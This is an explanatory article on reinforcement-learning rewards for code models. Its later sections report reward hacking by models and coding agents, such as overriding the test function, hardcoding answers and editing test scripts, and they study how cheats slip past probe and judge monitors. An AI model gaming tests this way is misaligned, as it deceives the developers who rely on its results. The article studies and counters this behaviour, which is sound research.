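Another remedy is to sample hard tasks more heavily, since they may be the most worth learning from. *DRIVE* (2025) adds a second training stage that concentrates on hard problems and draws many more programs for each. If each program has a 1% chance of passing every test, drawing 64 programs instead of 16 raises the chance of at least one full pass from 15% to 47%.

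More sampling doesn't help if the model never writes a passing program. Partial credit can help, because programs that pass 10% and 30% of the tests get different rewards and so different advantages. For most of training with Wang and colleagues' partial-credit reward, fewer than 25% of groups gave no update.

Partial credit also reduces the effect of a faulty test. If one of 20 tests expects a wrong answer, a correct program gets 0 under a binary reward and 0.95 under a pass-rate reward. With a binary reward, developers have to find tasks with faulty tests and remove them. The Klear-Reasoner team assumed that many of the problems that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, rarely or never solved had flawed tests. They dropped those problems and got better results by training on the rest.

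### What each reward favors

Partial credit gives extra signal, but it rewards passing more tests rather than solving the whole problem. In their 2026 study of pass-rate rewards, Li and colleagues describe a task that asks, for each cell of a grid, for the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each cell. The division works only on the exact product, which becomes enormous on a large grid. The program passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time. Making it fast enough would require a different method.

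Compare a model that always writes programs like this with one that passes every test half the time and none the rest of the time:

| Reward | Fully correct half the time | Always passes 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Pass rate squared | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Pass rate to the fourth power | 0.50 | 0.498 |
| Binary plus half the pass rate | 0.75 | 0.42 |

A binary reward favors the first model, while a pass-rate reward favors the second. A user who can run tests would want the first, because two draws give a 75% chance of a correct program, while the second model never produces one. Squaring the pass rate still leaves the second model ahead, and raising it to the fourth power puts the first only slightly ahead. Combining the pass rate with a binary reward works better, because the first model then stays ahead as long as the pass rate's weight is less than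 about 1.5 times the binary reward's.

All-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards are both highest for a model that passes every test every time. They differ in how they score models that fall short of this, which includes every model still in training.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Adding graded terms to a reward is called reward shaping, and there is a known way to do it without changing which behavior is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in 1999. Suppose an agent moves through a series of states, and a function Φ, called a potential, estimates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the bonus

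F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The bonus is positive when things improve and negative when they get worse.

For code, a state could be the part of the program written so far, with γ equal to 1. Suppose the potential starts at 0.1, rises to 0.4 and then to 0.7 as the model writes, and is defined as 0 once the program is finished. The bonuses are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7, which add up to −0.1. For a worse program whose potential goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and then to 0, the bonuses are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which also add up to −0.1. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the total is always minus the starting potential, and the bonuses can't favor one program over another. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, a bonus that doesn't have this form can change the best behavior in some environments.

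A pass rate awarded for a finished program doesn't have this form. A program that passes 84% of its tests scores 0.84, and nothing subtracts that reward at the end, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Turning the pass rate into a potential-based bonus, as the theorem requires, wouldn't help GRPO either. GRPO uses only each program's total reward, and the bonus would add the same constant to every total in the group, so the advantages wouldn't change. This kind of shaping is useful only when the training algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

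Developers often use bonuses that lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that gets a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system that turns a language model's feedback into rewards should use a potential or explain why it doesn't.

*COBALT* (2026) comes closer to the potential-based form. It trains models to repair their code over several attempts and adds to the reward 0.1 times the difference between the new pass rate and the best earlier one. Three successive attempts that pass 20%, 50% and 90% of the tests would earn bonuses of 0.03 and 0.04 for the two improvements. Nothing cancels these bonuses at the end, but they are small. For the main reward, *COBALT* uses stages instead of the raw pass rate because models trained on the latter in early trials learned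 to keep writing partly correct programs.

### How a dead end gets reinforced

Suppose a GRPO group contains the slow program from the grid task, two programs that use the right method but have a bug, and one that fails everything. Their pass rates are 0.84, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.303. The table also shows what happens when a fully correct program joins the group:

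| Program | Pass rate | Advantage, group of four | Advantage, with a correct program | The same, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.84 | 1.58 | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| Right method, one bug | 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Right method, another bug | 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Fails everything | 0 | −1.19 | −1.31 | −0.50 |
| Correct | 1 | – | 1.37 | 2.00 |

With the pass-rate reward, the update on the group of four makes the slow program more likely and the two nearly correct ones less likely. A binary reward would not have changed the probability of any of the four. Adding a correct program to the group helps, but the pass-rate reward still reinforces the slow program, giving it about two thirds of the correct one's advantage.

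This can hold a model back for many updates. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which each possible output has its own score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Under policy-gradient training, an output's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the average). Suppose the correct program has a probability of 0.1%, the slow one has 10%, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.085. The correct program's score then grows at a rate of 0.001 × 0.915, or about 0.0009, while the slow one's grows over 80 times as fast, at 0.1 × 0.755, or about 0.076. As the slow program becomes more likely, the correct one becomes even rarer. The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start, and that giving the mediocre output a low reward avoids the delay.

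In a real network, training on one program also changes the probability of similar ones, and the paper shows that a mediocre output doesn't necessarily hinder learning if it resembles the best one. A program with one bug left probably helps the model reach a better one, but the slow grid program may not.

The paper's experiment used writing instructions instead of code. Each prompt had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and Qwen3-1.7B got either half a point for each constraint it met or one point only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one with half points, and could learn both faster with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

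### A controlled comparison on code

Li and colleagues compared binary and pass-rate rewards for code by training three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and testing them on 403 newer ones. Each run made 768 updates, or about 14 passes over the training problems, and each update used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. The runs had no KL penalty, and for each model they differed only in the reward.

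They used GRPO and a related method called RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the averages over the two test sets:

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
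| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On pass@1, the two rewards gave nearly equal results in three of the four comparisons, and the binary reward was clearly better in the fourth. On pass@16, the binary reward was better in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Perhaps the pass-rate reward leaves the model with fewer different approaches to a problem.

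The pass-rate reward didn't help the model solve many new problems either. In the first comparison, for 97% of the training problems, either both trained models produced at least one correct program among their samples or neither did. Of the test problems, 15 were solved only after binary training and 8 only after pass-rate training.

With GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the lead faded as training went on. The effect was weaker with RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the difference. If one program in a group of four passes 20% of the tests and the others pass 10%, GRPO gives the best program an advantage of 1.73. It gives the same advantage to a program that passes every test when the other three pass none. RLOO gives 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. GRPO therefore learns quickly from small differences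 in pass rate, whether or not those differences are meaningful.

Two refinements also failed to beat the binary reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Weighting tests by difficulty, following MiMo, gave 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and then the binary reward gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout.

The experiments used small models and Python contest problems, and neither training method used a critic (the second network in PPO). The settings weren't tuned separately for each reward, and the difficulty weights only approximate Xiaomi's, which aren't fully public.

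### Why more signal didn't mean more progress

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate adds little because programs tend to pass or fail all the tests together. Among groups of programs that produced any update, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs passed some but not all of the tests.

They then checked whether the updates pointed toward correct programs. They took an early version of a model trained on pass rates and found 392 tasks where none of its 16 programs passed every test but DeepSeek-R1 could write one that did. For each task, they made one small update from the model's own 16 programs and measured whether DeepSeek-R1's correct program became more likely. On most tasks its probability barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the update made the original clearly more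 likely under either reward.

Updates from single programs in the same group tended to cancel out, because some made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely.

To find out how often this comes from misleading pass rates, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. A program counted as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on shortcuts that happened to pass tests, or was too slow. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, as in the grid example.

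That percentage depends heavily on the judge. It was 23.0% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and the same instructions, and it ranged from 21.5% to 57.4% across eight combinations of judge and instructions. A second measure varied less. In 29–37% of tasks with both harmful and helpful programs, the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In the rest, the best helpful program did at least as well, so the pass rate is a noisy but somewhat informative guide to progress.

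The labels are also open to question. A different algorithm can be just as correct as the reference solution, and a slow program is sometimes a good start. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models with binary rewards that left out tests above a certain input size. These models wrote more programs that were too slow, while models trained with the large tests wrote more programs that gave wrong answers. Both solved nearly the same share of hard problems. On one problem about falling bars, both kinds of model first tried the same fast but wrong method. The model trained on small tests then switched to simulating the bars step by step, which was fast enough, and succeeded in all five attempts. The model trained on every test kept revising the fast method and failed all five times.

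### Where partial credit has helped

Several other studies favor partial credit, and most of their results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. In *Klear-Reasoner*, training with a pass-rate reward gave a score of 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 59.2% for an all-or-nothing reward. Those runs lasted only 100 updates, though, and one would expect partial credit to lead early on. *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that rewarding the share of tests passed worked better, but it trained a model to rewrite prompts over several steps, not to write code.

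The clearest success comes from tasks that a model can't solve at all. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built puzzles around Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by colored tape, and invented a new programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen them before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to write a single correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle. The three ways of training it went very differently:

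- With a binary reward, it learned nothing, because no program ever passed.
- With a pass-rate reward, it improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct.
- With a pass-rate reward first and a binary reward afterwards, the share of correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The pass-rate phase apparently made full passes just common enough for the binary reward to reinforce them. In a group of 16, a single full pass gets an advantage of 3.87, so even rare successes have a strong effect.

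The same recipe gave Li and colleagues no improvement, probably because their models could already solve many of the training problems and so could earn a binary reward from the start. Progress on those problems may then have carried over to harder ones. The recipe also failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the pass rate rose a little and stalled, and the model never wrote a correct program. Practice on a related family of easier puzzles could replace the pass-rate phase, but practice on a different family of similar difficulty didn't work.

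Partial credit may also need better weights. Wang and colleagues point out that most test suites contain many easy tests and few hard ones. On 53% of the problems in their training source, more than 90% of the tests were so easy that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. The pass rate then mostly measures success on easy tests, which is why program E beat program H at the start of this section. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

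w = e^(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ)

where ρ is the share of sampled programs that pass the test, N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ, α sets how much extra weight hard tests get, and δ is a tiny constant. If the 18 easy tests in the earlier example all have one pass rate and the 2 hard ones another, dividing by N alone gives each hard test nine times the weight of an easy one. The weights change as the model improves. VeRPO also keeps a binary term, which it reduces slightly for each extra attempt.

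These are the chances of solving a problem when Qwen3-8B could make up to four attempts and see the test results in between:

| Reward | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 91.2% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 91.7% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's binary term alone | 91.6% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's binary term plus pass rate | 92.1% | 32.0% | 35.8% |
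| Full VeRPO | 93.1% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

The pass rate alone did worse than the binary reward on the two harder benchmarks. Adding it to a binary term helped a little on all three, and the new weights helped more. About 3 of the 8.8 points gained on Codeforces did not come from partial credit, since VeRPO's binary term alone scored 34.7%. VeRPO's advantage over the binary reward was also much smaller with a single attempt, averaging 1.3 points. This makes VeRPO's results easier to reconcile with the failure of the difficulty weights tested by Li and colleagues, who trained on single attempts and kept their weights fixed.

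Partial credit can come from static checking, which looks for errors without running the program, as well as from tests. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a reward based on static checking worked best on hard training problems. The resulting model scored 67.1% on HumanEval, while one trained on test results alone scored 53.9%. On LiveCodeBench the scores were much closer, at 15.5% and 14.9%. On easier problems, other rewards did better, and some combinations of rewards made the model's answers longer without making them more accurate.

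For changes to existing software, developers can combine a strict rule with a graded one. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward that is 0 if a change breaks any of the project's old features. Otherwise it is the share of the new requirements that the change meets, so meeting 3 of 12 earns 0.25. This prevents an agent from making up for a broken old feature by adding new ones, as it could under a plain pass rate over all the tests. With 95 old tests and 5 new ones, for example, a change that passes every new test but fails two old ones would have a pass rate of 98%, while doing nothing would already earn 95%.

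## Dropping or penalising programs that cheat the tests

An incorrect program can pass the tests by accident or by cheating. It cheats if, for example, it returns stored answers or replaces the code that runs the tests. Researchers call this cheating *reward hacking*. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do it, whether or not the model intends anything, because a program that cheats successfully earns the same reward as a correct one.

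### Why training presses harder than selection

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment with a deliberate flaw. Each prompt names the function that will run the tests, and a program can replace that function by defining its own with the same name. In a smaller study they ran in December 2025 with an earlier version of the environment, the small open model Qwen3-4B tried to do this in only 0.09% of its programs before training.

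Someone who draws 16 programs for a task would get an override (a program that replaces the test function) about 1.4% of the time. Training in this study drew 256 programs per update, so an override appeared about once every four updates, and each one that earned the full reward made the next more likely. Because these increases compound, raising the odds of an override by 10% at every update would take its frequency from 0.09% to about 65% in 80 updates. In the study's runs, cheating programs outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 updates.

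Using unit tests to select programs, unlike using them as rewards, does not change the model. Selection can raise the share of cheats among the programs it keeps, but it does not make the model more likely to cheat on the next task.

Cheating also transfers between tasks more easily than honest problem-solving, because the same override works on every contest problem, while a correct solution to one may help little with the next. If the model can't solve a task and one program in a group of 16 cheats, that program is the only one to pass, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone correct program would get.

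This suggests that cheating should spread more slowly when the model can solve more of its tasks, and Wong and colleagues found that it does. When Qwen3-4B initially succeeded in an average of 20% of its attempts, cheating took over in all ten training runs. On an easier set, where it initially succeeded in 49%, cheating took over in six of ten runs and began about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of those runs changed little. When a pass-rate reward replaced the binary one, cheating began only slightly later, and the difference could have been chance.

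In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters 325 times on LeetCode tasks with two loopholes, one of which involves overwriting. They recorded when at least half of the sampled programs cheated. Models that cheated more before training didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. Sampling more programs per task made models reach it sooner, as did ordering the tasks from easy to hard.

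The last result is compatible with the benefit of easier tasks. Mixing easy tasks in throughout training keeps honest successes in every batch, but putting them first leaves a long stretch of hard tasks at the end, when few honest programs pass the tests alongside those that cheat.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns how cheating spreads from a few small training runs. From ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted when cheating would typically take over in the larger one, with a median error of 11.3%. Using the simulator to help choose the order of tasks nearly doubled the time before cheating took over.

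### How often coding agents cheat

Those environments contain a deliberate flaw, and the models train on it for hundreds of updates. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested how often finished products cheat. In *EvilGenie*, they gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, a file for its solution, some of the tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could read and edit. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and did not tell the agent about them.

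Nine problems were faulty, for example because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. The researchers reported these separately:

| Agent and model | Cheated, 145 sound problems | Used a partial shortcut, 145 sound problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 2 |

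A partial shortcut might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but not outright cheating, since it may be the agent's best effort. The much higher rates on faulty problems make sense, because hardcoding may be the only way to pass a test that rejects valid answers.

These three models date from 2025. The benchmark also covers newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and shows no clear trend in cheating over time across all developers. Anthropic's later reasoning models, however, cheated less than its earlier ones. The researchers caution that newer models may cheat less only because they can solve more of a fixed benchmark honestly, and may still cheat as much on harder tasks.

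Developers' own figures show a similar fall. According to Anthropic's 2025 system cards (safety reports published with its models), Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests on 5% of a private set of tasks that invite cheating, and an automatic classifier flagged 14%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. The evaluator METR found cheating in 2.3% of GPT-5's attempts at longer and more complex tasks.

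Cheating remains a problem even at low rates. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes cheating on machine learning tasks by using the test data. Deng and colleagues also cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that loopholes in training tasks had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them.

*EvilGenie* also tested ways to detect cheating. Held-out tests added little, even though a program with stored answers to the visible tests should fail on new ones. On the sound problems, nine solutions from the three agents passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Two of these were cheats, three were partial shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

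The held-out tests also missed three of the five known cheats. Two of those programs had already failed the visible tests, despite storing some of the answers. In the third case, Gemini edited the test script, but its program was correct. Three of Claude's partial shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones.

Language models that read the solutions did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 caught every known cheat and shortcut from Codex and Claude Code and raised one false alarm. But people reviewed only the solutions that at least one method had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so every method may have missed some of the same cheats or shortcuts. Contest solutions are also easier to read than changes to a large codebase, where other researchers have found such judges much less reliable. Held-out tests are still useful as a first check that takes little compute, since no program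 with hardcoded answers passed all of them on a sound problem.

### Screening and penalties

Suppose a monitor flags a program as a cheat during training. The developer can respond in two ways:

- **Screening** removes the program from the update. The algorithm computes the group's mean and standard deviation from the remaining programs, and the flagged one gets no advantage at all.
- **A penalty** leaves the program in the group but subtracts an amount λ from its reward.

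In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, a program earned 0.5 for being valid Python and another 3 for passing the tests. An honest failure therefore usually earned 0.5, while a correct program or a successful cheat earned 3.5. Take a group with one correct program, one cheat that the monitor flags, and two honest failures. GRPO gives these advantages:

| | Correct | Cheat | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
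| No monitor | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Screening | 1.41 | none | −0.71 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 4 | 1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

A penalty of 3 gives a cheat the same reward as an honest failure. If the group contains no correct program, all the rewards are then 0.5 and there is no update. Screening also produces no update in that case. Only a larger penalty would train the model against the cheat.

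The two methods also correspond to different objectives. Let r(y) be the reward of program y before any penalty, and let c(y) be 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 otherwise. The idea behind screening is a constraint:

maximize E[r(y)] subject to P(c(y) = 1) = 0

That is, get the highest average reward without ever cheating. But screening enforces the constraint only on the training examples, not on the model. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the screened update follows the gradient of

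E[r(y) | c(y) = 0]

which is the average reward among unflagged programs. To see this, let b be that average. Its gradient is E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π(y) | c(y) = 0], and this is what the update estimates when it drops the flagged programs and subtracts the mean of the rest.

A penalty instead puts a price on cheating and adds it to the objective:

maximize E[r(y)] − λ × P(c(y) = 1)

Now compare two models, with a simpler reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Model F never cheats and solves half its tasks. Model G cheats on 90% of tasks and solves half of the rest. If the monitor is perfect, the objectives score them like this:

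| Objective | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Screening | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Screening out programs that cheat removes the reward for cheating but doesn't discourage it, because the share of programs that cheat doesn't affect the score. A penalty does discourage cheating, but the result then depends on choosing the right penalty weight λ.

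### The December 2025 comparison

In their first study, the three researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. They used GRPO with 16 programs per problem for 200 updates, and repeated each setup with three random seeds. The model wrote its programs without a reasoning step. For the final evaluation, the researchers renamed the test function to check that the model had not just memorized one name.

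With no intervention, the trained model cheated 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

With a monitor that flagged every cheat and nothing else, the cheating rate was about 0% with a penalty of 3 and 0.9% with screening. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it.

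Real monitors make mistakes, so the researchers tried four imperfect ones. They made two by randomly reversing the perfect monitor's verdicts, 10% of them for one and 30% for the other. The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They had trained it on examples of this kind of cheating. The fourth was Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each program and gave a verdict.

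Penalties generally prevented cheating better than screening did. With the probe, one of the three screening runs ended in cheating, compared with none of the three penalty runs. The Claude judge was right only about half the time during training, mostly because it flagged so many honest programs, but it caught about 85–95% of the cheats, which was enough for the penalty to give some protection. Two of the three screening runs with this judge ended in widespread cheating.

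Screening harmed honest problem-solving less than penalties did. After adjustment for monitor accuracy, the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than the penalized ones (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 4.3 points).

Across all five monitors, with three seeds each, cheating ended up above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. If the two methods were equally risky, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The comparison therefore suggests that penalties are safer, but it includes too few runs to establish this.

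### Why screening let overrides spread

Some cheating remained even when screening used perfect flags and kept every flagged program out of the updates. The monitor flagged a program only if it replaced the test function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. A program that replaced the function but also solved the problem counted as correct, so it stayed in the group and received the full reward.

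A group of 16 programs might contain three correct programs without an override, one correct program with an override, four programs that cheat and eight that fail without cheating. Screening drops the four that cheat, and each correct program gets an advantage of 1.41. The only remaining override is in a correct program, so the update makes overrides more likely.

With a penalty of 3, the correct program with an override gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the four cheats gets −0.58. These five advantages sum to −0.58, so on balance the update discourages overrides. Every token in a program gets that program's advantage, so penalising a cheat also discourages the override, which the correct program contains too.

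A model that habitually writes overrides will also write them for problems it can't solve, and each of those overrides is a cheat. The monitor keeps removing these cheats, but that doesn't weaken the habit.

Wong and colleagues later showed that this can be a serious problem. They used ten seeds and 400 updates instead of three and 200, and cheating took over in four of the ten runs that combined screening with perfect flags. In an example run, screening removed all the cheats, but most of the remaining programs contained overrides. Their remedy is a monitor that flags more than strict cheating, so that screening also removes most attempts to cheat.

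That remedy has a drawback, because screening out too many programs makes the missed cheats more influential. Suppose a monitor misses 10 cheats in a batch of 256 programs. They make up 4% of the batch, but 18% of what remains if the monitor removes 200 other programs. In one of the early probe runs, screening removed more than half of the programs, and cheating then spread quickly.

### Why penalties hurt honest programs

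If the monitor wrongly flags a correct program, screening only loses an example, but a penalty can train the model against correct code. A penalty of 3 lowers the program's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as the reward for a program that fails without cheating. The update then makes the correct program less likely whenever its group contains a success that the monitor did not flag. A monitor with 30% of its verdicts reversed does this to almost a third of all correct programs.

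Even a deserved penalty applies to the whole program, so training also discourages ordinary lines of code until, over many updates, the penalty concentrates on the override that the penalised programs share. The researchers suggest that a monitor flagging individual tokens might reduce this damage, though it would be harder to build.

### How large a penalty has to be

The single penalty run that broke out in December 2025 used the monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed. The penalty was 3, equal to the reward for passing the tests, which sounds like enough to make cheating pointless. But the monitor caught only 90% of cheats. A caught cheat earned 0.5 and a missed one earned 3.5, so the average was

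0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A program that failed without cheating earned only 0.5, so cheating was the better option on problems the model couldn't solve, despite the penalty. After about 50 updates, a few cheats that went undetected got high rewards. By about update 100, cheats made up a fifth of all programs, and their average reward had settled near the predicted 0.8.

The size of penalty that would have prevented this follows directly. If the monitor catches a share q of cheats, a cheat earns 3.5 − qλ on average. For that to be less than 0.5,

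λ > 3 / q

If 90% of cheats are caught, the penalty has to exceed 3.33. With a penalty of 4, a cheat earns an average of 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.10, well below what an honest failure earns.

This rule assumes that the monitor never flags honest failures. If it flags a share a of them, they earn 0.5 − aλ on average, and the condition becomes λ > 3 / (q − a):

| Cheats caught | Honest programs flagged | Penalty must exceed |
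|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3 |
| 90% | 0% | 3.33 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.75 |
| 70% | 30% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 50% | no penalty is enough |

A less accurate monitor therefore needs a larger penalty and applies it to more honest programs. In the fourth row, a correct program that is wrongly flagged gets a reward of −4 or less, while an honest failure that the monitor misses gets 0.5.

A smaller penalty can be enough if the model often succeeds honestly. With a penalty of 3 and the monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, an honest attempt on a problem the model solves with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s − 0.3 on average. This exceeds the 0.8 from cheating if s is above 20%. Wong and colleagues put the model's average solve rate at about 35% when cheating breaks out, which makes an honest attempt worth about 1.25. Cheating therefore earns more only on harder problems, those the model solves less than 20%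 of the time, which fits their finding that cheating took over less often on easier tasks.

The same reasoning explains why small penalties worked in *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic environment from the section on filtered training data. Khalifa and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to an honest solution, 0 to a failure and 1 − p to a cheat, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A cheat always earned more than a failure, yet all three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. GRPO makes a cheat less likely if it earns less than its group's average. If 80% of a group solves the problem honestly, the average is at least 0.8, so even a cheat that earns 0.75 becomes less likely.

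The penalties in *Countdown-Code* also reduced cheating on other tasks. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. Honest performance on the arithmetic task kept improving during training. Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced cheating, but honest success fell to about 40% with a mild instruction and to zero with a strict one.

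### When a larger penalty backfires

The later Qwen3-4B experiments varied the penalty from 1.5, half the reward for passing the tests, to twice that reward. A penalty of 1.5 is too small to satisfy the rule even with a perfect monitor, and penalties that light didn't reduce cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed it more effectively.

But the heaviest penalties could stop the model from learning to code. In one setup, the penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion, up to a maximum of 6, so almost every program lost some reward. The average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for passing the tests, so a real attempt that failed could earn less than a program that did nothing and looked harmless. In 40% of the runs with this setup, the model ended up writing useless programs, such as a function that just returned its input. Overall, this happened in only 12 of the paper's 670 training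 runs.

Penalties also did much worse with monitors that were not trained on this kind of cheating. Most penalty runs ended in cheating when Wong and colleagues replaced the original probe with one trained on general examples of deception, and also when they used a general-purpose judge. Training can make a monitor less accurate over time, and penalties increase that risk, so the researchers now recommend screening when the monitor is a probe. They found no such benefit from screening with a judge.

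Only this group has compared screening and penalties directly, using one small model. Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties but not screening during reinforcement learning.

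## Tests written by adversarial generators

Screening and penalties target programs that cheat. An incorrect program can earn the full reward without cheating if the tests don't check for its errors. Catching such programs requires better tests, and several groups now train models to write them by rewarding the models when their tests make programs fail.

### Why fixed suites wear out

A fixed test suite becomes less informative as the model that trains on it improves. Training removes the mistakes that the tests catch, since only those lower the reward, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the tests miss. Many suites are also small. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-A1* that even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question.

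Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly tests can become less effective. Their system, UTRL, trains a test writer and a code writer in turns. After the first turn, the tests caught 62.6% of sampled programs. The researchers then trained the code writer to pass those tests, and the share caught fell to 37.5%.

Part of that fall reflects real improvement in the code writer, because a sound test never rejects a correct program. But the trained code writer solved only 15.3% of the evaluation tasks. If that rate applied here, about three quarters of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. More training for the test writer brought the share of programs caught back up to 44.7%, and a third round added little.

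### Hard inputs have hard answers

A test writer has to choose an input that a wrong program gets wrong and work out the correct output. A task in *Code-A1* shows why this is difficult. A function must find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without returning the same set twice. One model's program passed all eight human-written tests even though it could return duplicate sets. It sorted the list and searched it from both ends but didn't skip repeated numbers.

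A test writer might try any of these inputs:

- `[1, 2, 3]` with a target of 6. The answer is obvious, but almost every wrong program finds it too.
- Thirty small numbers with many repeats. The faulty program would almost certainly give some set twice, but the right answer might contain dozens of sets. If the test writer leaves one out, the test rejects every correct program.
- `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` with a target of 0. The only answer is −2, 1, 1, and the faulty program gives it twice.

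The trained Code-A1 test writer produced the third test. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes such tests as a "sweet spot", hard enough to trigger an error but easy enough for the model to predict the output. The paper's system, UTGen, learned from a fixed set of examples. ACE, the filtering method by Huang and colleagues described earlier, checks only that programs don't crash, so it doesn't need to predict outputs. It would miss the error here because the faulty program never crashes.

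### ATGen: changing the reward and changing the bugs

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained a test writer with reinforcement learning on 16,822 wrong programs that GPT-4o-mini had written for contest problems. Each step works like this:

1. The test writer reads a task and a wrong program, then writes one input and its expected output.
2. The system runs a reference solution on the input. If the outputs match, the test is sound.
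3. The system runs the wrong program on the same input. If the test is sound and the program fails, the attack succeeds.
4. GRPO updates the test writer with the reward

   R = w₁ × R_acc + w₂ × R_attack + w₃ × R_format

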